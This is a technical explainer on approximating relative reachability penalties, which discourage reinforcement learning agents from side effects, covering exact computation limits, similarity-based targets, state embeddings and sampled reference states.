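# Approximating state reachability in large and continuous environments

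## What a reachability penalty computes and why exact computation fails

Designers subtract a reachability penalty from the reward of a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward) to discourage it from damaging its environment. The penalty grows as the agent makes other states of the environment harder to reach than they would be if it had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, proposed the version that later papers cite, and revised it in 2019.

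Reachability penalties are meant to address side effects. A reward function specifies a task, but no designer can list everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. In the usual example, a robot carries a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the reward depends only on quick delivery, the robot does best by walking straight through the vase. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as any disruption that is unnecessary for the objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have walked around it, whereas a cooking robot has to break eggs to make an omelette. A penalty is used instead of a ban because the large reward for an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while a few saved seconds should not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

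### The penalised reward

The formal setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. A state describes the whole environment, so it includes the condition of the vase as well as the position of the robot. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. One of the actions is usually a no-op, with which the agent does nothing for one step while the rest of the environment carries on. At each step the agent receives

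r − β·d

where r is the task reward, d the penalty and β a weight that the designer sets. If β is too small the agent behaves as before, and if it is too large the agent gives up the task.

Everything in d rests on reachability, which measures how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y:

R(x;y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, separate from the one the agent applies to its task reward. With γ = 0.9, a state three certain steps away has reachability 0.73 and a state twenty steps away has 0.12. If no policy ever arrives, N is infinite and the reachability is 0. The same quantity obeys a recursion:

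R(y;y) = 1, and otherwise R(x;y) = γ · max over actions a of Σ p(x′|x,a) · R(x′;y)

The equation takes the best next action, averages over the states x′ to which it may lead, and discounts by one step. This gives the value function of an agent whose only reward is 1 for arriving at y, so each target state is a separate reinforcement learning problem. As γ approaches 1, R approaches the highest probability with which any policy ever reaches y, which is either 1 or 0 in a deterministic environment. An undiscounted penalty therefore covers only irreversible effects, while a discounted one also covers effects that take the agent time to reverse.

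The penalty compares the current state with a baseline state, which is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing. Older methods compared it with the starting state, which goes wrong when the environment changes on its own. In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it, and an agent measured against the starting state can lower its penalty by taking the dish away. "Doing nothing" can mean doing nothing since the start or doing nothing only on the last step, and the two baselines differ when effects are delayed. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whether or not the agent acts on the next step. By the time it lands, the last-step baseline also contains a broken vase, so the comparison misses the damage unless the designer also simulates the future.

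Writing s for the current state and b for the baseline state, the relative reachability penalty is

d(s;b) = average over all states y of max(R(b;y) − R(s;y), 0)

Each state contributes the amount by which it has become less reachable, or zero if it has become more reachable. The cut-off at zero prevents an agent from offsetting a loss with an unrelated gain. For example, an agent that replaced the sushi with a vase might have as many options as before, but the sushi would still be gone. The 2018 version added up the losses, and the 2019 revision averages them over all states, which keeps d between 0 and 1.

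The penalty takes a lot of computation because it averages over all states. A simpler rule would check only whether the agent can still return to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this rule in a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. A box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. On either route the agent ends up on the far side of the box, and agent and box can no longer both return to where they began. The return-to-start penalty is therefore at its maximum on both routes, and no value of β produced the safe one. With relative reachability, the agent took the safe route for β between 0.05 and 2, and scored 43 on a safety measure hidden from it, against 35 for the corner route. The problem does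 not depend on the size of the environment, because a penalty that has reached its maximum gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage.

### Ten vases in a room

Suppose a robot can stand at any of 100 positions in a room with 10 vases, each intact or broken. The room has 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 states. R has a value for every ordered pair of states, or about 10¹⁰ values, which take up some 42 gigabytes at four bytes each.

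The penalty is easy to work out by hand if the robot can get to every position and can break any vase but repair none. In the undiscounted case, with a baseline in which all the vases are intact, every state is reachable from the baseline. If the robot breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the 51,200 states in which that vase is intact, which are half of all states. Each of these contributes 1 to the sum and the others contribute 0, so d = 1/2. Breaking a second vase makes half of the remaining states unreachable and raises d to 3/4. After k broken vases, d = 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

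Krakovna and colleagues work through a two-vase version with four states and also get a penalty of 1/2 for breaking the first vase. They add a case in which the robot has broken vase 1, while in the baseline state vase 2 is broken instead. Only one of the four states is then reachable from the baseline but not from the current state, so the penalty is 1/4.

The penalty accumulates, as its designers intended, but in shrinking steps. The first vase adds 1/2 and the tenth adds 1/1024, although their owner may value them equally. The steps shrink because the average weights every state equally, and the 2018 version already suggested learning the weights from human feedback as an improvement. The shrinking steps are also a problem for approximating d, since an error of one thousandth is as large as the amount the tenth vase adds.

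Each additional vase doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of pairs of states, so a computer with four times the memory can handle only one more vase. With twenty vases, the room has about 105 million states and 10¹⁶ pairs.

### Filling the table in a gridworld

For the first experiments in 2018 the researchers computed the penalties with full knowledge of the environment. In the 2019 revision the agent builds up a table of R as it explores. At the outset each state is reachable from itself, and every pair of distinct states has the value 0, meaning unreachable. Whenever the agent moves from a state u to a state v, the algorithm performs a shortest-path update. For every x with a known path to u and every y with a known path from v, it joins the two paths through the new step and keeps the result if it beats the old value:

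R(x;y) ← max( R(x;y), R(x;u) · γ · R(v;y) )

Suppose the agent has moved from A to B and, on another occasion, from C to D. It now moves from B to C for the first time. This step sets R(B;C) to γ, R(A;C) and R(B;D) to γ², and R(A;D) to γ³, although the agent has never travelled from A to D in a single trip. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021), a mathematical study of learned reachability-like quantities, compares this way of joining paths to opening a new street in a city, after which every known route to one end of the street continues along every known route from the other end. The operation roughly doubles the length of the known paths, so the agent learns a great deal from each step. However, one step may change a large share of the table, which has 10¹⁰ entries in the ten-vase room.

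The update assumes deterministic dynamics, so it treats a transition that has happened once as certain to happen again. If a door opens on one attempt in ten, then after one success the table gives the next room a reachability of 0.9 (with γ = 0.9), while the true value, allowing for repeated attempts, is about 0.47. The table can also underestimate reachability because its entries start at zero, which makes a path the agent has not yet discovered look the same as one that does not exist. The agent therefore receives no penalty for cutting off states it has not discovered, and Krakovna and colleagues accept that side effects will still happen during training. They also relied on a model of the environment to work out the result of the no-op, and hence the baseline state.

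They wrote that the idealised penalty is not tractable in environments more complex than gridworlds, because it assumes that the agent knows all the states, can compute reachability between all pairs of them, and can simulate the environment to find the baseline. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) wrote that the computation needed to naively estimate every reachability function is quadratic in the number of states. Their test environment was SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life. The earlier gridworlds had dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions, and one billion states already make 10¹⁸ pairs.

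Exact computation can fail even in small environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for keeping possible future goals achievable, which in deterministic environments creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They tested an exact version on small boards modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban, where the agent collects coins and boxes block its way. It worked with two boxes and two coins but ran out of memory with three of each.

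Newer hardware does not change the quadratic growth, and some current work starts from a different penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes relative reachability as an earlier approach and builds on attainable utility preservation, which replaces the states with auxiliary reward functions (rewards unrelated to the task).

### What continuous states add

A real robot's position is a pair of real numbers, so its room has infinitely many states even without vases. Dividing the state space into a grid makes the number finite, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. An arm with seven joints has 10¹⁴ states if each joint can take 100 angles.

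Exact computation has a second difficulty, which more memory would not solve. If the robot's movements contain a little random noise, its chance of stopping at exactly one given point is zero. For a small circle around the point, halving the radius cuts the chance of landing inside on any one step to about a quarter, and as the circle shrinks to the point, that chance falls to zero. It remains zero however many steps the robot takes. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, states that if the only reward is 1 at a single state of a continuous space, the probability of reaching that state is usually 0, and so is every value function for that goal.

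In the penalty, R(b;y) and R(s;y) are therefore both 0 for practically every y, and so is their difference. The only exception is a state's reachability from itself, which is 1 by definition, but a single point has no weight in an average over a continuum. So the penalty is zero whatever the agent does, even if it breaks vases. A target such as "robot at exactly this point, vase intact" was already unreachable before the vase broke, because it requires the robot to be at an exact point, so breaking the vase doesn't change its reachability.

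The word "usually" in Ollivier's statement allows for exceptions. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* points out that in some noise-free environments with continuous actions, an agent can reach a state exactly. Removing the noise is not enough by itself, because an agent with a finite number of actions in a deterministic environment can reach only a countable set of points from its current state, and these too have zero weight in the average.

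Researchers who train agents to reach goals face the same problem and normally allow a margin. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by counting a goal as reached when the agent is within a small distance of it, and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes such thresholds as common practice. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the problem returns when the margin is close to zero, unless one divides the reward by the volume of the goal region. Dividing gives meaningful values even in the limit, but these are densities, which can exceed 1 and whose total can be infinite, so they cannot be used directly in a penalty made of numbers between 0 and 1.

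An approximation can change any of four parts of the formula. Similarity-based reachability relaxes the target y by giving credit for reaching a state close to it. The average over all states can be replaced by an average over a set of representative states. A neural network can replace the table that holds R. If the agent has no simulator, it can estimate the baseline state b from its own experience of no-ops.

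## Deciding which states count as the same target

In continuous environments, exact targets leave the penalty at zero. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give the agent credit for coming close to a target, in an appendix to the 2019 revision. The designer supplies a distance δ between states, and an agent in state s earns the credit e^(−δ(s,y)) towards the target y. The credit is 1 at the target and falls as the distance grows, to 0.90 at a distance of 0.1, 0.37 at 1 and 0.007 at 5. Most of the difficulty is in choosing δ, which the appendix leaves open.

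### Partial credit

Discounted similarity-based reachability adds up the credit over time:

R(x;y) = max over policies π of Σ (1 − γ) · γᵗ · E[e^(−δ(sₜ,y))], for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₜ is the state in which the agent finds itself after following π for t steps from x. Up to the factor 1 − γ, this is the value function of an agent whose reward in each state is the similarity of that state to y. The weights (1 − γ)·γᵗ add up to 1, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The undiscounted version counts only where the agent ends up:

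R(x;y) = max over policies π of the limit of E[e^(−δ(sₜ,y))] as t → ∞

Krakovna and colleagues prove that the first formula approaches the second as γ approaches 1, provided the limits exist. They also prove that both formulas reduce to the exact definitions under the indicator distance, which is 0 between a state and itself and infinite between any two different states. With this distance, every step before the agent reaches y earns e^(−∞) = 0, and every step from its arrival onwards earns 1. If it arrives after N steps, the weights on the steps that earn 1 add up to γ^N, which is the exact reachability.

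This proof assumes that the agent can stay in y once it has arrived. In the sushi example, the conveyor belt moves after every action, so the state "dish on the third square" lasts for one step. Suppose the agent can reach such a state with certainty in three steps and γ = 0.9. The state's exact reachability is 0.73, but the formula counts only the single step in y and gives 0.073. The undiscounted formula gives 0, where the exact value is 1. A penalty built on these formulas therefore underestimates the loss of any state the agent cannot stay in. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) avoids the problem by explicitly assuming that an agent that reaches its goal enters an absorbing state and collects the reward at most once. With partial credit there is no single moment of arrival, but a designer could let the agent choose when to stop and collect the credit, discounted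 by the steps taken so far. Under the indicator distance, this variant agrees with the exact definition even for states that do not last.

### Too lenient and too strict

Suppose the robot is standing still, the target is the scene in front of it with the vase intact, and δ assigns a distance of only 0.1 between that scene and the same scene with the vase broken. In the baseline state the robot is already at the target, so the reachability is 1. After it irreversibly breaks the vase, the best it can do is stay 0.1 away from the target, so the reachability is e^(−0.1) = 0.905. The measured loss is 0.095, while the true loss is 1. In the room with ten vases, this loss applies to half of all states, so the penalty for breaking the first vase is 0.048 instead of 0.5.

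Raising the weight β does not fix this, because β multiplies every effect equally. If the robot also wedges a cabinet permanently out of place, and δ is 3 for that change, the measured loss is 0.95, ten times the loss for the vase. A β high enough to protect the vase would therefore penalize disturbing the cabinet ten times as heavily.

Partial credit improves how the penalty accumulates in one respect. If distances add up over vases, breaking k vases gives an undiscounted penalty of 1 − ((1 + e^(−0.1))/2)ᵏ. The tenth broken vase then adds 0.031, about thirty times the 1/1024 it adds to the exact penalty.

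A distance can also be too strict. Let u be the distance between the target and the closest state the robot can reliably get to with the vase intact, and v the distance between an intact vase and a broken one. If the two add up, breaking the vase produces a measured loss of

e^(−u) − e^(−u−v) = e^(−u) · (1 − e^(−v))

With u = 0.1 and v = 5, the loss is 0.90, close to the true value. But if the robot can stop only to within a centimetre of a chosen point, and δ measures position in millimetres, then u = 10 and the loss is at most 0.00005, however large v is. Every target is practically unreachable from the start, so the robot can break the vase with almost no penalty. A thousand small details that the robot cannot restore, each contributing 0.01, also give u = 10. A usable δ must be small for differences that the agent cannot control or that nobody minds, and large for differences that matter.

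### Coordinates, pixels and chosen features

Raw coordinates seldom meet this condition. Their units are arbitrary, so the weight of a vase against a metre of floor depends on how someone happened to write down the state. They also treat two points on either side of a wall as neighbours. If the robot locks itself out of a room, it still earns nearly full credit for targets just behind the wall. (Embeddings trained to encode temporal distance, the number of steps between states, would put the two sides far apart.)

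Comparing states pixel by pixel gives little weight to small objects. In a 64 by 64 pixel image, a 6 by 6 vase covers less than one per cent of the area, while a change in the light alters every pixel. The distance between images of the same room at noon and at dusk can easily exceed the distance between images of an intact vase and a broken one.

Goal-reaching research usually uses a fixed margin, which is equivalent to setting δ to zero within some radius and to infinity outside it. In a penalty, this is cruder than graded credit. If a state with a broken vase is at a distance of 0.1 from the intact state, graded credit measures a loss of 0.095, while a margin of 0.2 treats the vase as intact and measures no loss.

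Researchers usually also restrict a goal to a few chosen features of the state. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a test environment in which an agent moves a red and a blue cube on a four-by-four grid. A state contains the positions of the agent and both cubes and what the gripper is holding, but a goal names only one cube and the square where it should end up. This suits the task because the agent's final position doesn't matter. But a penalty based on such goals would cover the loss of the second cube only if the designer had included goals for that cube too. The designer would again have to list what the agent should leave alone, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

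### What an embedding keeps

A state embedding is a learned vector φ(s) that represents a state, and δ can be the distance between two such vectors. This avoids choosing features by hand. An embedding can be as small as the single number that Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife. But the training objective determines which differences between states the vector preserves, and researchers choose that objective for purposes other than measuring damage.

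**Reconstruction.** An autoencoder compresses an image into a short vector and is trained to rebuild the image from it. The error is usually summed over pixels, so encoding whatever fills most of the image reduces it the most. *TaskSense* (2026) reports that preserving the whole scene substantially degrades later performance when the relevant objects take up only a small part of it. According to *StarWM* (2026), reconstruction overemphasises irrelevant detail, while objectives without reconstruction can lose key information about the environment. *StarWM* therefore reconstructs only the regions that a learned attention mechanism selects, but its eight-by-eight attention grid can be too coarse for tiny objects, so the vector could still omit a small vase on a cluttered shelf.

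**Predicting the agent's actions.** Another option is to drop the image as a training target and train the embedding so that the next vector is easy to predict from the current one and the action. On its own, this objective has a trivial solution in which every observation gets the same vector. The distance between any two states would then be zero, so all reachabilities would be 1 and a penalty based on them would always be zero. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, prevent this collapse with inverse dynamics, in which a second network has to infer from two successive vectors which action the agent took between them.

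They tested this on images of coloured dots. With one dot that the actions moved freely, nearly all the variation in a 64-dimensional embedding lay along two directions, and neighbouring positions remained neighbours in the embedding. They then added a second dot that moved at random. The embedding still had only as many significant directions as there were controllable quantities, so it had discarded the random dot.

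Discarding what the agent cannot influence keeps u small, as a penalty requires, but the objective can also discard things the agent does influence. If a robot walks forward into a vase, its own change of position is enough to identify the action, and the state of the vase adds no information about it. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) regularises its one-step version so that the embedding holds the minimum information needed to capture the inverse dynamics, and that minimum need not include the vase. The same applies to a cat that wanders by itself until the robot leaves the front door open. Objectives that span several steps might keep more. Ivashkov and colleagues cite theoretical results that such objectives can recover control-relevant information under certain assumptions, but these results cover only settings with finitely many underlying states.

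*CF-JEPA* (2026) uses the inverse-dynamics loss to divide the embedding into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, and reports better robustness than with the standard loss. This division is useful for a penalty because a designer could give the uncontrollable part a smaller weight instead of none. The penalty would then include what happens to the cat, but also changes in the light.

**Bisimulation.** This method groups states by what they lead to, whatever they look like. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the distance for a fixed policy as

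D(s,s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γ · W(P(s), P(s′))

where r is the reward under that policy and P the distribution of the next state. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other, with the length of each shift measured by D itself. Two states are close if they earn similar rewards now and lead to states that are close in turn. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual training method, which adjusts the embedding until distances between vectors match D.

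Suppose a delivery robot's policy takes it around the vase, and two states differ only in whether the vase is intact or broken. Both states earn the same reward, so the first term is zero. The robot moves on in the same way from both, so D now equals γ times D one step later, which equals γ² times D two steps later, and so on. The only bounded solution is D = 0. The two states therefore count as the same target, and breaking the vase incurs no penalty. The result would be different if the shards slowed the robot down, but then the vase would count only as an obstacle.

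Bisimulation thus most reliably removes the things a side-effect penalty is meant to protect, because they don't affect the task reward. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) drops the reward term and argues that it is not fundamental for learning an embedding that ignores visual noise. This removes the dependence on one task, but it also means that D = 0 for every pair of states solves the equation. Something else in the training therefore has to keep states apart, and it determines whether the embedding still distinguishes a broken vase from an intact one.

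### As coarse as possible

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan pointed out that reachability would be useless if it meant returning every air molecule to its old position. Krakovna answered that the representation should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in the human reward function. A representation that treated all states as one would be too coarse, because it would not distinguish a green vase from a red one, and someone may prefer green. The representation can omit the exact positions of the molecules in the vase, because people don't care about them.

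The proposal matches the condition on δ, with human preferences determining which differences matter. It also resembles bisimulation with the human reward function in place of the task reward. But a designer who had that function could give it to the agent and would hardly need a penalty. To avoid requiring it, Krakovna suggested taking the features from the agent itself. She hoped that a household assistant that had learned to carry out tasks for people would also have learned to represent the objects in the room, somewhere in the higher layers of its network. Combinations of these features could then define the targets. She said she had not tried to implement this and did not know how difficult it would be.

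She said that a useful impact measure probably has to contain some information about human preferences. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether this matters depends on whether the water was special to someone. Preferences could enter through the representation or through the weights on different targets, and she thought a good enough representation might make the weights unnecessary.

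The proposal's weakness is that the features an assistant learns depend on its training tasks. Arranging flowers gives it a reason to encode vases, but delivering boxes may not. The training tasks therefore need to involve everything people care about, because anything they leave out could be damaged, accidentally or deliberately.

Hyeon and colleagues provide the nearest test of whether acting produces good features. Their agents consist of a high-level policy that proposes intermediate goals and a low-level policy that chooses actions to reach them, with an encoder that compresses the goals in between. They compared four ways of encoding a goal on simulated tasks with a robot arm and cubes:

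| Goal encoding | Success with two cubes | Success with three cubes |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw goal) | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Autoencoder | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Learned from value estimates | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Learned together with the low-level policy | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Their explanation is that the raw goal contains irrelevant detail that makes intermediate goals hard to predict, and that the autoencoder has to retain much of this detail to reconstruct the goal. With camera images as input, the success rate on the cube task was 0.53 with the encoder learned together with the policy and 0.05 with the value-based one. So learning an encoder together with a policy can produce features that are both compact and useful, as Krakovna hoped. But these tasks are about moving cubes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the encoder would represent an object that no task involves.

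Hyeon and colleagues also prove that an encoding can preserve every value exactly and still merge goals that require different actions. On a line of integers, for example, the distance |s − g| is enough to compute the value of goal g from state s, but it is the same for a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right. A penalty needs only the values, but the merger becomes harmful if δ compares targets in the merged space. Two goals three steps away, one with the vase intact and one with it broken, could then receive the same vector, and reaching the second would earn full credit for the first. An encoder can therefore yield correct reachabilities and still be unsuitable for deciding which targets are the same.

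Park and colleagues' dual goal representations use no rewards or preferences, and describe a goal by its temporal distances from all other states. In principle this description distinguishes an intact vase from a broken one, because a goal with the vase intact is infinitely far from every state in which it is broken, whereas a goal with the vase broken is not. But it also registers a permanent scratch under the carpet, since it separates all goals that differ in how reachable they are, so it is too fine by Krakovna's standard. Park and colleagues prove that it filters out noise, in that two observations of the same underlying state receive the same description. However, the theorem assumes a given mapping from observations to underlying states, and that mapping already determines which differences are noise.

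In practice, Park and colleagues train an approximation. Across 13 tasks with coordinates as input, it achieved an average success rate of 41%, against 34% for raw goals. On the larger of two puzzles with images as input, raw goals achieved 65%, while all five learned representations scored 0%. They attributed this to encoding the current state and the goal separately, because the method with raw goals also dropped to 0% when they made it do the same. A method that measures the distance between embeddings also encodes the two states separately, so it may fail in a similar way.

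Higher success rates are weak evidence that a distance is accurate. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) computed exact temporal distances in simulated mazes and used them to describe the goals. Over five tasks with one learning algorithm, the mean success rate was 48% with exact distances and 51% with learned ones. They also added noise to the exact distances. At the strongest setting of one type of noise, the rank correlation between the represented and true distances of far-off goals fell from 1.00 to −0.41, which means their order was partly reversed. Success fell by only 6.4 percentage points with one algorithm and 5.1 with the other, and neither drop was statistically significant.

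These experiments cover only navigation from fixed data with coordinates as input, and manipulation tasks may be more sensitive. Still, an agent can evidently navigate a maze with a badly wrong representation of distant goals. A penalty, however, uses each distance directly, as a number the agent weighs against reward. A designer can check these distances without training an agent, by encoding pairs of scenes that differ only in one broken object and comparing them with pairs that differ only in lighting.

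## Sampling reference states instead of summing over all of them

Tolerant targets make the penalty meaningful in continuous environments, but they don't reduce the number of targets to check. Because the penalty is an average, a designer can estimate it from a sample of targets. In 2018, Krakovna expected a practical version to consider the reachability of "representative states" instead of all states.

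### How large the sample has to be

Write ℓ(y) = max(R(b;y) − R(s;y), 0) for the loss of a single state y. The penalty is the expected loss of a state y drawn at random, with all states equally likely:

d(s;b) = E[ℓ(y)]

The estimate draws K reference states y₁, …, y_K and averages their losses:

d̂(s;b) = (1/K) · Σ ℓ(yₖ)

Both reachabilities in ℓ must refer to the same y. An agent that does nothing is in the baseline state, so using the same y makes every loss exactly zero and the agent gets no penalty, whichever states are sampled. If the designer drew one sample for s and another for b, the penalty would include chance differences between the two samples.

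Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, a standard bound on how far the average of K independent samples strays from the true mean:

P(|d̂ − d| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2Kε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, K must be at least ln(40) / (2 · 0.01²), or about 18,400. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so the same 18,400 samples are enough for the room with ten vases (102,400 states), the room with twenty vases (105 million states), and a continuum of states. Smaller errors require many more samples, though. An error of at most 0.1 takes 185 samples, and an error of at most 0.001 takes 1.8 million.

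The bound covers one comparison between a current state and a baseline state. An agent makes many such comparisons, and if they all use the same sample, the chance that at least one has a large error increases. Replacing ln(40) with ln(40·M) is enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 for M comparisons at once. For all 10¹⁶ pairs of states in the room with twenty vases, that gives about 203,000 samples. The number of samples needed for this stronger guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the size of the state space.

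Sampling saves less computation than this suggests. A table of R needs one column per reference state, so sampling 100 reference states shrinks the table for the ten-vase room from 42 gigabytes to 41 megabytes. But each column still needs an entry for every state the agent might be in, so with twenty vases, 100 columns take up 42 gigabytes. Only a method that generalises across states, such as a neural network, avoids this.

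### What a small sample misses

If a side effect makes 0.1% of states unreachable, a random sample of 10 reference states has a 99% chance (0.999¹⁰) of missing all of them. The sample needs about 3,000 states to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

| Reference states | Error bound at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a loss of 0.1% of states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 90% |
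| 1,000 | 0.04 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 18,400 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 million |

A sample can include an affected state and still give a poor estimate of the effect. If one state in a sample of 10 is affected, the estimate is 0.1, a hundred times the true value of 0.001. Estimating an effect this small to within 10% takes about 380,000 samples.

Small samples are good at detecting the loss of a whole object but bad at detecting losses that affect only a few positions or combinations. Breaking the first vase removes half of all states, and a sample of 10 random states misses this only once in 1,024 times. But permanently blocking one spot in a room with 1,000 positions removes only 0.1% of states, even if a person can reach the light switch only from that spot. Breaking the tenth vase is also hard to detect, because it adds only 1/1024 to the exact penalty.

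### Finding states to sample

These calculations assume that the designer can draw states uniformly. In the room with ten vases, the designer can do this by picking one of the 100 positions at random and tossing a coin for each vase. This approach fails in most environments, because most combinations of features are not real states. A random combination may put two boxes on the same square, or a cube in the gripper and on the table at once, and random pixels produce noise. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) uses an environment in which the agent sees two handwritten digits and its actions change which digits they are. There are 3.6 billion possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of digits, and a random 28 by 56 pixel image would practically never show any of these pairs.

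An impossible target is unreachable from both s and b, so its loss is zero. If only one sampled target in a hundred is possible, the estimate is on average a hundredth of what it should be. Multiplying β by 100 corrects the average, but 99% of the samples still contribute nothing, so K must also be 100 times larger to include the same number of possible targets.

The usual remedy is to sample states the agent has already visited from its replay buffer, the memory of its past experience. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019), which plans routes between camera images, does this because sampling new states would mean generating photo-realistic images. The sampled states are all real, but frequently visited ones are overrepresented. Unequal weights are not necessarily a mistake. Krakovna said on AXRP that future tasks that are much more likely than others could have a higher weight. But the number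 of times a robot has crossed a patch of floor is a poor measure of how much anyone will need that patch later.

A sample of visited states can also bring back the flaw of the return-to-start penalty. If a robot has never broken any of the ten vases, every vase is intact in all the states it has visited. Once it breaks one, it can no longer reach any of its reference states, so the estimated penalty jumps to 1, its maximum, and the robot can break the other nine without further penalty. For breaking a second vase to increase the penalty, the sample must contain states in which the first is broken and the second intact. The robot can only have visited such states by breaking a vase during training.

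**Generated states.** A generative model can produce states that are not exact copies of past ones. *Skew-Fit* (2019) trains one to approximate a uniform distribution over a set of valid states that is unknown at the start. The agent practises reaching goals drawn from the model, and the model learns from the states the agent visits. The method greatly increased coverage of the state space, and a real robot using it learned to open a door with a 95% success rate. The penalty requires a nearly uniform distribution over valid states, and *Skew-Fit* analyses when the model converges to one. Until then, the model may omit valid states or generate impossible ones, which dilute the penalty.

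**Landmarks.** A designer can also pick visited states that are far apart. *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching* (2019) draws a large uniform sample from the replay buffer and selects landmarks from it by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the state farthest from those already selected. *Landmark-Guided Subgoal Generation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this favours states at the frontier of what the agent has visited, and adds a separate store of novel states. In *Successor Feature Landmarks for Long-Horizon Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent tends to travel to rarely visited landmarks, acts randomly there for a while, and adds the new states it finds as landmarks.

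These three methods choose landmarks for planning and exploration, and using those landmarks in a penalty causes three problems. Landmarks are not independent random draws, so Hoeffding's bound does not apply. A plain average also gives a landmark in a remote corner as much weight as one in a crowded region, though the designer could correct this by weighting each landmark by the share of states for which it is the nearest landmark. Finally, if the chosen distance puts a scene with a broken vase very close to the same scene with the vase intact, farthest point sampling is unlikely to select both.

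### A store of 100 encountered states

For their 2020 experiments with future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues used a small store of visited states. It supplied the goals on which they trained a neural network to estimate reachability, and it worked as follows:

1. The store holds 100 states that the agent has encountered.
2. Whenever the agent encounters a state that is not in the store, the new state replaces a randomly chosen stored state with probability 0.01.
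3. After each step the agent takes, the algorithm draws 10 of the 100 stored states at random and updates the network's estimates for those 10 goals.

They also approximated the reward for keeping future tasks achievable by sampling 10 possible tasks, instead of averaging over all goal states as the exact definition requires.

Each time the agent encounters a state outside the store, a given stored state has a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.01 × 1/100) of being replaced. A stored state therefore lasts 10,000 such encounters on average, and half of the stored states are gone after about 6,900. If an episode includes 20 of these encounters, a stored state lasts about 500 episodes. The agents trained for 50,000 or 100,000 episodes, depending on the environment, so at that rate the store's contents would be replaced many times.

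The store keeps only one copy of each state, which somewhat reduces the advantage of frequently visited states. If half of the agent's steps lead to states outside the store, a state it visits on one step in 100 is in the store about two-thirds of the time, and a state it visits on one step in 100,000 is there about 0.2% of the time. The agent visits the first state 1,000 times as often as the second, but the first is only about 330 times as likely to be in the store.

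The store can contain only states that the agent has encountered. If a door stays closed throughout training, the store has no states from the room behind it, and the agent can block the door permanently without losing access to any reference state. The same is true of states that the agent could reach but never did, and of states that only a person could bring about.

The agent's behaviour also affects which states it encounters. In these experiments, the agent at first acted entirely at random, then gradually less so, and took no random actions in the last 1,000 episodes. Early in training, random actions produce many states with boxes in odd positions, which are useful as reference states. Later, the agent mostly repeats its preferred route. The rule against duplicates limits the effect of this repetition, since a route through 20 states can fill at most 20 of the 100 places. Still, the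 agent's choices determine what it will be penalised for, so it can influence the penalty.

### Learning policies for reaching distinct states

In their 2019 revision, Krakovna and colleagues suggested that the agent could also get representative states by learning a set of auxiliary policies for reaching distinct states. They took the idea from Gregor and colleagues, whose method estimates empowerment, a measure of how many different states an agent can reliably reach.

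In this method, an option is a policy that decides when to stop. The agent picks an option Ω in state s₀, follows it, and stops in a final state s_f. A second network, q, then tries to infer from s₀ and s_f which option the agent followed. The agent's reward is

r = log q(Ω|s₀,s_f) − log p(Ω|s₀)

where p is the probability of picking Ω. With 30 equally likely options, the reward is log 30, or 3.4, if the network is certain of the right answer, and 0 if it can only guess. Options that end in the same place are impossible to tell apart and earn less, so training pushes them towards different places. In a gridworld that pushed the agent in a random direction with probability 0.2 after each step, Gregor and colleagues trained 30 options in this way, and each learned to end in its own small area.

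A penalty could use the final states as reference states and the policies to estimate reachability. Each reference state would be one the agent has reached, and the reference states would be spread out without anyone having to define a distance. In the environment with handwritten digits, a later version of the method distinguished almost all of the 100 pairs of digits and ignored differences in handwriting.

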